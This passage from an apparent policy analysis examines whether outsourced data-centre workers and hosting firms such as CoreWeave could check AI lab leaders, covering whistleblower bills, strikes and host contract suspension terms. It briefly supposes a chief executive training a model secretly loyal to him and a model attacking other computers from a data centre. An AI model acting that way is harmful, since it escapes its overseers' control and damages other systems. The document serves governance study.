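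The Senate passed S. 4631, a bill to strengthen these laws, without objection on May 21, 2026. The bill would protect a contractor's employee who refuses an order that would require breaking a law related to the contract. It would also bar executive branch officials from asking a contractor to retaliate, according to the text in the Congressional Record (2026). Workers could not sign away these rights, even by agreeing in advance to arbitration. Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced a 2025 version with Senator Gary Peters, argued in *Q&A* (2025) that the millions of people who work for federal contractors should be "the eyes and ears" of taxpayers.

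On November 20, 2026, President Trump made reporting to Congress more complicated by ordering federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. The order does not mention employees and leaves the whistleblower statutes unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). But a contractor that breaches the order risks losing its contracts, and its managers may not know how to react when they learn that an employee has talked to a congressional committee. This may happen often from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and the new committee chairs begin the close oversight of contracts they have promised.

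### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley's other bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI. Its text is broader than commentators suggest when they describe it, as they usually do, as covering people at AI companies. A "covered individual" includes any employee or independent contractor, and an "employer" is anyone engaged in commerce who pays that person for work. A technician on a staffing firm's payroll therefore appears to qualify, with the staffing firm as the employer barred from retaliating.

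The bill would also cover reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning any lapse that could allow someone to steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. Technicians and guards are well placed to notice such lapses. An unlocked cage or a missing drive might be enough, and the worker wouldn't need to understand the model. Workers could also report violations of federal law during AI development, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only to reasonably believe what they report. Under similar federal laws, judges usually ask what someone with the same training and experience could reasonably have believed, which is fairer to an electrician than asking what an expert would have believed.

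A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement, damages and twice the back pay owed. These are not much of a threat to the employer of a low-paid worker. Double back pay for six months at the median guard's wage would cost a security firm about $36,000, before interest, damages and legal fees. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, and prison sentences for managers who retaliate deliberately. They also propose counting equity as back pay, which would greatly help a lab's researchers but hardly affect its guards.

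The bill's largest gap for outsourced staff is its definition of "employer". If a host tells a staffing firm to remove a technician who reported something, the host has not broken the bill's rule, because it pays the firm and not the technician. For concerns raised within the companies, the bill protects her if she tells a supervisor or investigator at the staffing firm, since that is her employer. She would have no clear protection for telling the host's security manager or the lab's safety team, who are much more likely to understand the problem.

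Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. That bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating the defense bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither measure passes before the new Congress convenes on January 3, supporters will have to start again.

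Congress could also displace the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most powerful AI systems, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law, according to the office of its co-author Lori Trahan (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only less strict state laws. It isn't clear how either version would affect SB 53's whistleblower provisions.

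### Protecting everyone with access

Gitau and colleagues want the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to cover anyone a company has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They mainly had outside evaluators in mind. An evaluator might notice that a lab had reported test results selectively, but she works for her own organization, which the lab may not pay.

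This wording would help some outsourced staff more than others. It would fit a vendor's employee with an account on a lab's internal systems well, but not an electrician with access to a building and its power supply. A server technician might be in between, because she can touch the machines that hold a model but can't use the model. But most outsourced staff are already employees under the bill, so they would gain more from a second change the analysis recommends, which would extend the ban on retaliation to any entity that can influence a person's work for the developer under a written contract. A host that asked for a technician's removal could then be liable, and so could the lab.

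Early drafts of California's SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers, as did a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. An expert panel that Newsom had convened also recommended including contractors and third parties. Between September 2 and 5, 2025, amendments narrowed SB 53's new protection to employees in safety roles, according to the Public Press. Soon after the bill passed, its author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he couldn't recall the details. Anthropic had provided "technical assistance" on the bill, and Wiener had held discussions with TechNet, a trade group representing AI companies, but the records the Senate released do not show who asked for the amendments.

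Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press why the companies objected. He said that as more people qualify for protection, more of them may use it unfairly, and that labs feared losing trade secrets and being "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers". His organization wanted to balance those concerns with public safety.

It makes little sense to exclude outsourced staff who know few of a lab's secrets from whistleblower protection for the sake of secrecy. An electrician's report on power use, for example, would contain few trade secrets. The concern is reasonable for a vendor's employee who has seen a lab's training methods, since they could reveal something valuable while reporting a minor problem, and a congressional office is not the safest place for that information. But these laws mostly protect reports to officials,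 not to newspapers.

Litigation costs are a better argument against including guards and technicians. These workers often quit, and staffing firms routinely move them between sites, so a reassignment will sometimes follow a report by coincidence. Gitau and colleagues want the law to presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise. That would help workers who have no evidence of a manager's motives, but staffing firms would have to defend more innocent decisions. Hosts might react by letting outsourced staff see even less. LawAI also mentions, in favor of narrow coverage, that people responsible for safety will probably file better-informed reports.

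Federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads protect contractors as well as employees who report safety hazards, the Public Press found when it compared them with SB 53. The comparison didn't measure how many weak claims those laws produce, so it doesn't settle how much of a burden they are. It does show that lawmakers have usually thought the reports worth having in other dangerous industries, where contractors also know trade secrets.

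### A technician in Texas

Suppose a Texas staffing firm sends a technician to a Texas data center that a hosting company runs for an AI lab in California. One night a supervisor from the hosting company tells her to remove some drives from a locked cage and hand them to a visitor from the lab, without recording it. She thinks the drives hold a model's weights. The visitor may be collecting faulty parts, or the lab's chief executive may be making a private copy of its most powerful model.

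California's whistleblower protections would not cover her because, according to LawAI, they apply only to employees whose contracts come under California law, and she works in Texas for a Texas firm. If the data center were in California, the state's general whistleblower statute would cover her, but she would still need reasonable cause to believe that somebody was breaking the law. A chief executive who copies his own company's model may be violating only company policy.

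Texas law offers very little protection. The state's whistleblower act covers only public employees. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), the Texas Supreme Court allowed private employees to sue if their employer fired them solely for refusing to commit a crime. A worker fired for refusing to hand over drives, for example, would have to show that handing them over was a crime. The decision does not protect someone who obeys the instruction and then reports it.

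An outsourced data center technician's best protection at present depends on whether a federal contract covers her work. The Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, and data center hosts also sell computing to the government. If her staffing firm is a subcontractor on such a contract, she could tell a member of Congress about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, and the firm could not lawfully dismiss her for it. If the machines in her hall do only commercial work, the firm's lawyers would argue that this protection doesn't apply. She probably doesn't know which is true, because nobody has to tell a technician whose contract pays for a server.

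Another federal law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects employees of a listed company's contractors who report fraud against shareholders, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014). The act might help her if the host was listed and had concealed a theft from its investors, but one unrecorded handover of drives is weak evidence of such concealment.

If the AI Whistleblower Protection Act became law, she would be much better protected. She could report the unrecorded removal of drives to a member of Congress, a regulator or the police without having to prove that the visitor was a thief, because the removal could be a security lapse that lets somebody steal an advanced model. The staffing firm could not dismiss her for reporting it or hold her to a non-disclosure agreement that forbade the report.

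Her position would be weaker if she told the host's security manager, the person she would most naturally go to. The manager might inform the lab, and the host might ask the staffing firm for a different technician. The firm might then stop offering her shifts without dismissing her. She could argue that her report contributed to the firm's decision, which is all the bill would require her to show. The firm would reply that it only followed its customer's request, and she would have no claim against the host or the lab under the bill as written.

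An outsourced worker in New York can already report a serious danger to a public body without identifying a violation of law. At a site in the European Union, a worker employed by a host company's contractor would be protected when reporting a lab if she had reason to believe it was breaching the AI Act. The EU's AI Office has opened a reporting channel specifically for AI, but European protection would be hard to enforce against an employer in Texas.

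Under current law, a contract technician who notices a missing drive should probably get advice before telling anyone on site. AIWI helps people find lawyers, who often work for free, and its Third Opinion service lets them ask independent experts questions anonymously without revealing confidential information. AIWI designed these services for people inside AI labs, but a technician who can't tell whether a drive was stolen or removed for repair may need them even more. She would have to find them on her own. Google and Modis had to post notices at Moncks Corner telling every worker about the right to discuss pay, but neither the host company nor the staffing firm has to tell her where to report a missing drive.

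## What outsourced staff can stop by refusing to work

A technician whose supervisor tells her to hand over drives without recording it can refuse. She may lose her place at the site, but the drives stay in the cage unless the supervisor finds someone else to fetch them. The effect of her refusal depends on how many other people could do the job, how soon they could arrive, and whether they would refuse too.

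A refusal can be as small as one person declining one task. A strike is a stoppage that workers organize together, usually to win something from an employer. Sabotage means damaging equipment or making it fail. It doesn't count as a check on leadership because it is a crime, can hurt people, and is hard to undo if the saboteur was mistaken. A mistaken refusal is easier to correct, since someone can do the job the next day.

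### The work that needs people on site

Hindustan Times' *What it's like to work in one of America's data centers* describes the rounds of James Waddy, a lead engineer at a million-square-foot data center in Ashburn, Virginia. He sniffs for burning equipment, feels tubes for cracks and looks for broken transformers. The site belongs to Digital Realty, a colocation provider whose customers include Oracle and Meta. Guards, cabling technicians and people who order supplies also work there. Estimates of a data center's permanent staff range from a few dozen to a few hundred.

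If all these people stayed home, probably little would change on the first day, because automatic controls run the power and cooling and most sites have spare equipment. Donnellan and colleagues found that 44% of operators most commonly install two complete sets of power equipment, and another 40% at least one unit more than they need. But spare equipment helps only if somebody maintains and tests it. Of the operators who had suffered a damaging outage, 89% thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it.

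Nobody seems to have measured how long a data center can run without staff, so the order of failures given here is inferred from the tasks staff do. Broken servers would probably pile up first, because a campus with many thousands of chips always has some that are failing. Users might not notice for a while, since other machines can answer their questions. A large training run is more exposed, because its chips work in step and somebody has to replace the ones that drop out. Power and cooling faults are rarer, but each one uses up a spare. Cleaning could wait longer than any of these repairs. After some weeks without repairs, the operator might shut down part of the site to protect the equipment.

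The effect of a stoppage also depends on how much downtime the customer can tolerate. Digital Realty now aims to keep its data centers running 99.9999% of the time, which allows about 30 seconds of outage a year. OpenAI's training sites are meant to tolerate almost nine hours a year, so a short stoppage that would embarrass Digital Realty might do OpenAI little harm.

Few of a data center's staff are on site at any moment, because their shifts must cover all 168 hours of the week. Filling one post around the clock takes about 4.2 people who each work 40 hours. The 357 permanent jobs that Crusoe promised at Abilene would therefore put at most about 85 people on site at a time, averaged over the week. That is about 11 in each of the eight buildings, including guards, electricians, cooling staff and server technicians. The 57 guaranteed jobs would put about 14 people on the whole campus, or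 fewer than two per building. Holidays and illness reduce both figures, and even fewer people work at night because some managers work office hours.

With a night shift that small, a few absent electricians could leave a campus with no qualified electrician, but their employer would need to find only a few replacements.

### The fire at South Korea's government data center

Very few workers can cause a very large disruption, as an accident in South Korea showed. On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data center that housed 647 government computer systems. All 647 stopped, including 436 that the public used directly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *436 Public Services Halted"… NIRS Fire Extinguished After 22 Hours*. The whole site went down, although Lee (2025), in *South Korean government struggles to restore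 services after data centre blaze*, reported that an early count confirmed direct fire damage to only 96 systems.

State auditors published their findings almost a year later. A contractor had won a project to replace batteries and hired a second company, which passed the work to two unlicensed firms. Those firms skipped safety measures such as turning off the power to the battery rack. The government took 95 days to fully restore services. The auditors put the damage, including social costs, at 351.1 billion won (roughly $260 million), almost six times the data center's own estimate, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

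The Daejeon fire showed how much a government depended on somebody three contracts away from the data center doing a routine battery job properly. We can learn little from it about workers' power, because nobody there was refusing to work. If the crew had walked off instead, the services would presumably have kept running and the contractor would have found another crew.

The most useful refusal would have been much narrower. The workers could have declined to work on the rack until someone turned off the power. A licensed electrician would have been trained to insist on this and could have lost his license if he didn't. The contractor had told the data center that outside workers were coming, but the center did not check whether their firms had licenses. Five months earlier, it had also turned away fire inspectors, saying its server rooms were a security zone. A lab could give the same reason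 for keeping out people who might raise objections.

### One crew or every crew

Dividing the work among employers changes the chance of a refusal. Suppose five crews work at a campus (guards, electricians, cooling engineers, server technicians and cabling workers). Each has a different employer, and each would refuse a certain order with probability 0.2, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one crew refuses is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The 0.2 is invented, since nobody has measured how often such crews refuse.

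If five crews each have an independent 20% chance of refusing an order, the chance that all five comply is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so at least one refuses about 67% of the time. The chance that all five refuse is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, roughly once in 3,000 cases. If all the workers had one employer and decided as a block, the chance of any refusal and the chance of a complete walkout would both be 20%. Under these assumptions, dividing the workers into five crews makes some refusal more than three times as likely and a complete walkout 625 times less likely.

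Whether dividing work among several employers makes refusal a stronger check depends on what the lab's leaders want done. Suppose a chief executive wants to move a group of servers to a private site. A guard has to open the gate, an electrician has to disconnect the racks, and technicians have to carry them out. One refusal holds up the job, so several employers are better than one. But if he only wants a few drives, and someone in any of five crews could bring them to him, he can ask one crew after another and fails only if all five refuse. Each crew that refuses does learn what he wanted, and could report it.

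Workers who want to shut down a whole campus may not need all five crews. The electricians alone could eventually force the operator to close halls if nobody replaced them. But the fewer crews take part, the easier it is for the operator to replace them.

The crews' decisions would not be independent. They might all read the same news about the lab, or all fear the same host. Suppose a scandal becomes public one time in ten and raises each crew's chance of refusing to 0.8. The rest of the time the chance is about 0.13, which keeps the average at 0.2.

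| How the crews decide | At least one refuses | All five refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 67% | 0.03% |
| Independently, except that an occasional scandal affects them all | 56% | 3.3% |
| All together, as a block | 20% | 20% |

The average number of crews that refuse is one in all three cases. When the crews' decisions are correlated, the refusals fall on fewer occasions, so the leaders more often meet no resistance, but the resistance they do meet is harder to get around. Even an occasional scandal makes a complete walkout about a hundred times more likely than if the crews decided independently.

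Information that reaches every crew at once is important because a guard and an electrician with different employers may not even know each other's names. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had a running count of signatures on their 2023 letter to the board. A union that represents workers at several companies can connect outsourced crews, and recent strikes give some idea of how unions use that power.

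### Strikes by engineers, guards and electricians

Strikes by data-center technicians are hard to find. The clearest attempt, at Meta's data center in Clonee, Ireland, never took place. In September 2024 Meta moved the engineers who look after the site's critical equipment from a six-week shift cycle to a four-week one. The change followed redundancies, Data Center Dynamics reported. The engineers' union, Connect, said they would have to work more nights and weekends, and called a 24-hour strike for October 7. It also warned Meta not to use non-union staff to cover the engineers' work, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported.

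The union Connect accused Meta of threatening to outsource the engineers' jobs if their strike went ahead, according to The Irish Times' *Accusation of 'union-busting' denied in Meta data centre dispute* (2024). Meta denied this. Few engineers were involved, and support reportedly fell in the last week, which the union blamed on company pressure (The Irish Times, 2024). Connect called off the strike and took the dispute to Ireland's Labour Court, promising to accept its recommendation.

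The promise did not bind the employer. The Labour Court's *Recommendation No. LCR23184* concerns 21 critical facility engineers and Runways Information Services, which Meta (2023) lists as its data center entity in Ireland. Runways declined to attend the hearing in September 2025. The next month the court declined to recommend a shift pattern without hearing the company's side, so a year after the planned strike the engineers still had no recommendation.

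These engineers were direct employees of a Meta company. If the union's account is right, the possibility that a contractor's staff would replace them helped prevent a strike. An engineer who already works for a contractor faces a similar risk whenever the client can switch to another firm.

In September 2026, about 14,000 outsourced security guards in California authorized a strike. They guard the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the software company Salesforce, and they work for security companies including Allied Universal, Securitas and GardaWorld, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). One union, SEIU-United Service Workers West, represents them, so they could decide together despite having different employers. Guards went on strike later that month, according to KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding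 Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026), though it is unclear what they won.

Jones (2026) reported in *SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage* that the guards complained of low wages, poor training, understaffing and a lack of family health care. None of these complaints concerned what the labs do with AI. The guards also worked at offices, where a strike can disrupt less than it could at a data center because many office workers can work from home. Still, the strike shows that guards from competing firms can act together at several labs at once. A union that can organize a strike over health insurance would have the means to organize one over another issue, if its members wanted it and the law allowed it.

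The electricians who install data cabling and security systems have more specialized skills. In 2024, 1,023 of them in Seattle struck for about two months, the first strike by their local branch of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) since the 1940s. They worked for contractors, but their strike stalled office projects for Microsoft and Amazon, according to The Real Deal's *Seattle electricians walk picket lines, stalling construction* (2024). A strike can therefore disrupt a client's projects even when the client is several contracts removed from the strikers and isn't their target.

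The strike won modest gains. The electricians wanted better pay, paid holidays, and radios for basements without a phone signal, where some had been trapped. They got a package worth $12.50 an hour more over three years and a committee to look into paid holidays, but no radios. According to Labor Notes' *Low Voltage Electricians Live to Strike Another Day*, their union ended the strike without asking them, just after they had rejected a nearly identical offer. After 90% of members voted against an earlier offer with a clause that would in effect have ended the right to strike, the employers dropped the clause.

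An electrician called Ryan has refused work for reasons much closer to the fears about AI labs. He told WIRED, in *Some Electricians Think Building Data Centers Is for Sellouts*, that he has never worked at a data center and probably never will, partly because he distrusts executives such as Elon Musk. As an IBEW member, he can turn down jobs the union offers him. Presumably someone else on the union's list takes those jobs, so his refusal keeps his conscience clear but doesn't delay the work.

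Construction unions have reasons to favor the industry. They have allied with technology companies against local opposition to data centers, according to Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*. The pipefitters' union estimates from an internal survey that its members work on more than 90% of US data center projects, the Associated Press (2026) reported. However, a construction trade association thinks only about a third of the workers on those projects are union members, as in other commercial construction. In Columbus, Ohio, data centers account for 60% of the work of one IBEW local, according to Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026). The local's officials would have reason to hesitate before joining a fight with the industry.

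### How employers keep a site running

The host company's simplest response to a refusal is to ask the staffing firm for a replacement, which works best when only one or two people refuse.

Many union contracts also ban strikes for as long as the contract lasts. In much of the electrical trade, either side can send a dispute over a new contract to an arbitration body that the union and the employers run together. Labor Notes reports that this makes a strike nearly impossible in many IBEW locals, and that a union official has boasted of a "strikeless construction industry". Employers can also set up a separate gate so that workers from other trades can enter the site without technically crossing the picket line. In Seattle the union explicitly did not ask other trades to walk out. If one crew went on strike at a data center with five employers, the other four crews might keep working.

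Strikers are easiest to replace when their jobs need little special training. When outsourced guards at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London planned more than six weeks of strikes in 2022, the hospital told visitors that it did not expect any interruption to security (Great Ormond Street Hospital, 2022). In March 2025, New York State dismissed 2,000 prison guards who refused to return after a 22-day strike, and the National Guard helped run the prisons (Hill, 2025, *National Guard helps run New York prisons as state fires 2,000 guards*). A government that considered a lab's computing vital could send soldiers to guard the gates, but it would have a harder time finding soldiers who know the cooling system.

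Low-paid outsourced workers sometimes win by staying on strike longer than their employer expected. About 100 cleaners, guards and support staff at three British government departments struck for 46 days against ISS, the contractor that employed them, which had offered a 2% raise. They won full sick pay and wages above the benchmark set by the Living Wage Foundation, a charity, according to the TUC, Britain's federation of unions. But paying cleaners more costs a contractor little compared with losing a government customer. If outsourced workers at an AI lab demanded that its chief executive stop doing something, their employer could not grant this, however long they stayed on strike.

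A lab can also move its work to other sites. OpenAI rents computing capacity from at least five companies, and software can shift users' requests from a troubled site to another within minutes if the other has room. Training is harder to move because it normally needs thousands of closely connected chips, and a lab seldom has that many idle. A stoppage at a training campus could therefore disrupt a lab more than one at a site that handles users' requests, even though users wouldn't notice it.

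### Scarce technicians and the prospect of robots

The workers' main advantage is that skilled people are scarce. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 53% of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates in 2026, up from 46% a year earlier. The shortage is worst among junior operations staff and electricians, with 38% of operators reporting a gap in each. For electricians, that share has risen 13 percentage points since 2023. Very large AI campuses need a great deal of electrical equipment, and older workers are retiring. Fortune (2026) cites projections that the US will need more than 300,000 new electricians over ten years to meet demand from AI, while about 20,000 retire each year.

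An employer that can't fill its vacancies will hesitate to dismiss an electrician for refusing one task. The electrician also has less to fear from dismissal because competitors are hiring. Among operators, 28% said they had lost some staff to competitors. But he would probably earn less if he had to leave the industry. Hourly maintenance and installation jobs at data centers pay about 42% more than similar jobs elsewhere, according to research by the hiring site Indeed, reported by Hindustan Times.

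The hiring figures probably overstate what a crew could achieve by refusing. They concern permanent jobs, and a company with many data centers can cover a strike for a few weeks with managers and staff from its other sites. Guards, who have the least training and are the easiest to replace, are also not among the survey's leading skills gaps. Technicians who are in demand may, like guards, leave instead of refusing.

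Robots could make the shortage matter less. Robot dogs already patrol some sites, but they don't repair anything, and there is little public evidence of robots that replace parts in working data centers. Operators are also wary of letting AI control equipment through software. In Donnellan and colleagues' survey, only 16% of respondents would let a well-trained AI system change the configuration of power and cooling equipment, and 31% would let one adjust settings such as temperature within fixed limits. Trust in AI had fallen since 2025 for most of the uses the survey asked about.

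Most of those operators run ordinary data centers, and AI labs are likely to be bolder with their own technology. OpenAI's head of data centers already wants to rethink designs that suit human bodies. But the first robots to repair servers will break down too, and the people who fix them will probably work for the manufacturer. They would be another outside crew that could refuse to work.

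## When the hosting company refuses to serve a lab

When a crew refuses to work, the host can look for another one, but the host's executives control the machines themselves. If CoreWeave's management decided to stop serving OpenAI, a few administrators could cut off OpenAI's access to CoreWeave's servers, and OpenAI could not bring in substitutes to restore it.

The contract determines what the executives may do. Hosts and labs usually keep their contracts secret, but CoreWeave, a publicly traded company, has filed some of its contracts with the US securities regulator, with the most sensitive details blacked out. These contracts distinguish suspension, which interrupts the service while the contract continues, from termination, which ends the contract.

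### CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI

Altman and CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, signed CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI in May 2025. It covers "bare metal" computing, which means that CoreWeave supplies and repairs the servers while OpenAI runs its own software on them. Unless OpenAI itself asks for a suspension, CoreWeave may suspend the service only in these cases:

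- A law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction expressly requires it.
- A regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand.
- The two companies have agreed on an outage, for example for maintenance.
- An event beyond CoreWeave's control, such as a natural disaster or a war, interrupts the service.
- OpenAI has failed to pay bills it doesn't dispute, and a grace period has run out.

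None of these depends on CoreWeave's own opinion of what OpenAI is doing with the computers. Even when a court or the police order a suspension, CoreWeave must notify OpenAI immediately if the law allows, help if OpenAI wants to challenge the order, and restore the service as soon as possible.

Terminating the agreement is hardly easier for CoreWeave. Either company can end it if the other commits a material breach and doesn't correct it within a set number of days, which CoreWeave redacted. But CoreWeave gave up the right to terminate over OpenAI's unlawful use of the service or violations of its acceptable use policy, the rules on what customers may do with its machines. Its only remedy in those cases is indemnification, meaning OpenAI covers the cost if somebody else makes a claim against CoreWeave. After a termination for any reason, CoreWeave normally has to keep the service running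 for a transition period, whose length it also redacted.

CoreWeave can learn little about OpenAI's work. It may not look at OpenAI's data except to comply with the law, and it may collect statistics only about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates and how much of the capacity is in use. Intrator would therefore know about as much about the work as his electricians do. Anything CoreWeave's people learn by "inspection or observation" can also count as confidential, and CoreWeave must bind its staff and subcontractors to similar secrecy. The contract makes an exception for disclosures that the law compels but not for volunteering a suspicion to a regulator, although a court might refuse to enforce the clause against someone who reported a crime. OpenAI may test the security of CoreWeave's systems, and CoreWeave needs OpenAI's approval to subcontract any core part of the service to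 an outside company.

Suppose a researcher who had just left OpenAI convinced Intrator that its chief executive was training a model to be secretly loyal to him. Intrator could go to the authorities, but they might have no law to apply. He could also cut OpenAI off, but that would break the contract. The agreement caps the damages each company can owe the other and mostly excludes compensation for lost revenue, but neither limit applies to willful misconduct. If a court found that a deliberate shutdown was willful misconduct, CoreWeave could owe OpenAI for all its losses. Intrator would be risking his company on one person's account, with no right to check whether it was true.

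OpenAI's other contracts may differ. A CoreWeave financing document that Boardroom Alpha reproduces refers to a separate agreement with OpenAI from March 2025. The order forms for particular purchases also override the May agreement where they conflict. OpenAI has promised far more money to Oracle and Microsoft than to CoreWeave.

### Different terms for Meta and Anthropic

CoreWeave kept more freedom in CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta. The table compares the two.

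| Subject | Contract with OpenAI | Contract with Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Only in the cases listed above | At CoreWeave's "sole discretion" for emergency maintenance or the security of its network; also for government demands and unpaid bills |
| Unlawful use, or violation of the acceptable use policy | CoreWeave can claim indemnification but cannot terminate | A breach, for which CoreWeave can terminate if it is material and Meta doesn't correct it |
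| Giving information to the government | When the law requires it | Also to investigate security risks or to address fraud |
| Strikes | Not on the list of events that excuse CoreWeave from providing the service | On the list |
| What the customer owes if CoreWeave terminates | Partly redacted | All remaining fees, minus what CoreWeave earns by reselling the capacity |

If Meta's leaders used CoreWeave's servers to commit a crime, CoreWeave would have a contractual reason to leave and a claim to the remaining fees. It would also plausibly have reason to act quickly to protect network security, for example if a model began attacking other computers from its data center.

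If technicians went on strike and Meta's service failed, CoreWeave would owe Meta nothing. To be excused under its OpenAI contract, it would have to argue that the strike was a "similar unforeseeable event". CoreWeave therefore has more reason to settle quickly with a crew that serves OpenAI, or to replace that crew.

Neither company has explained why OpenAI got stricter terms. A lab about to depend on one supplier for a large training run has an obvious reason to insist that the supplier can't interrupt it, and CoreWeave wanted the business. The labs that most need this check may also be the ones best able to negotiate it out of their contracts.

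Anthropic accepted much looser terms from SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which acquired xAI and its Colossus data centers. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing there. Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX would not have to show a breach, according to SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. Musk then wrote on X that he had committed to only 180 days, with the notice period applying after that. Reuters noted that the filing did not mention the 180-day limit, in Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*. Anthropic's prospectus also gives 90 days, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).

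Three months' notice is too long for an emergency, because a chief executive who was about to misuse a model would know when service would end and could finish before then. The clause is better suited to a dispute that develops slowly, such as a lab's refusal to admit inspectors.

### Amazon and Parler

Hosting companies have cut off other kinds of customers. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), stopped hosting Parler, a social media app popular with the American far right, on January 11, 2021, five days after the attack on the US Capitol. Amazon called the suspension a "last resort" to prevent Parler from harboring violent plans to disrupt the presidential transition. It said Parler was unwilling and unable to remove posts calling for the rape, torture and assassination of politicians, technology executives and others, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end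 for Parler Judge denies restoration on Amazon*.

Amazon relied on its acceptable use policy when it cut off Parler. The legal blogger Eric Goldman explains in *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services* that Amazon had told Parler several times that users' posts violated the policy, and that Parler did not deny such posts existed. Parler sued for breach of contract, violation of antitrust law and interference with its business, and asked the court to make Amazon restore the service in the meantime. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused on January 21 in *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021). Judge Barbara Rothstein said she was rejecting only Parler's case for an immediate order, not dismissing its underlying claims.

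Parler had been off Amazon's servers for ten days when a court denied its motion to have service restored. A host can therefore keep a customer offline early in a lawsuit, even if the customer might eventually prove a breach of contract. Such a delay would hurt a lab, because its customers would go to competitors and its training would stop.

OpenAI would have a much better case against CoreWeave than Parler had against Amazon. Amazon could point to a policy and a series of warnings, but CoreWeave agreed not to suspend OpenAI's service for violating CoreWeave's policy, so a judge would have more reason to order it to restore service. Amazon also didn't need to inspect any private data, because Parler's users had published the posts, whereas nobody outside a lab can read its training runs.

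### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's September 2025 decision to disable services to an Israeli military unit is closer to the case of a lab, because the customer's work was secret. On August 6 The Guardian alleged that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft announced on August 15 that it would review the allegations. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

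Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli defence unit but kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel. Its review had found preliminary evidence supporting press reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). The New Arab reported that the company described the move as enforcing its terms of service.

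Microsoft's employees had been protesting against its work for the Israeli military, and a dozen were fired or arrested, according to The New Arab. Protesters also held a sit-in at Smith's office. Their group, No Azure for Apartheid, pointed out that Microsoft acted less than a month later, according to a copy of a Verge article on techyes. But Microsoft had announced its review well before the sit-in, so the sit-in cannot have caused it, though it may have influenced the outcome. The Guardian's article seems to have mattered more. The employees wanted Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military, but a spokesperson for the group said the "vast majority" of the contract remained.

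The unit had kept a huge archive of intercepted calls in a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands, and appears to have moved it out of the country within days of the article, seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which relays The Guardian's reporting. Amazon did not comment.

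A lab under suspicion could do the same. Its weights would probably take up far less space than an archive of phone calls, so it could copy them to another host while the first host was still investigating. A half-finished training run would be harder to move.

Microsoft opened the review after journalists with sources inside Israeli intelligence published the allegation, and does not seem to have discovered the problem itself. Similarly, a host is most likely to act against a lab after someone with inside knowledge has spoken publicly. Whistleblowers could therefore depend on hosts to stop the machines, and hosts could depend on whistleblowers to learn what the machines are doing.

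### Musk's warning to Anthropic

No host appears to have publicly cut off a lab over how the lab used the host's computers. Musk has come closest. When SpaceX and Anthropic made a data center deal in May 2026, he wrote on X that SpaceX would provide computing to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity", and that it reserved the right to take the computers back if their AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

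It isn't clear that the right exists in writing. Fortune (2026) called it a "kill-switch clause" but noted that the formal press release did not contain it. If SpaceX can end the agreements on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, a written clause would matter mainly by letting it act faster.

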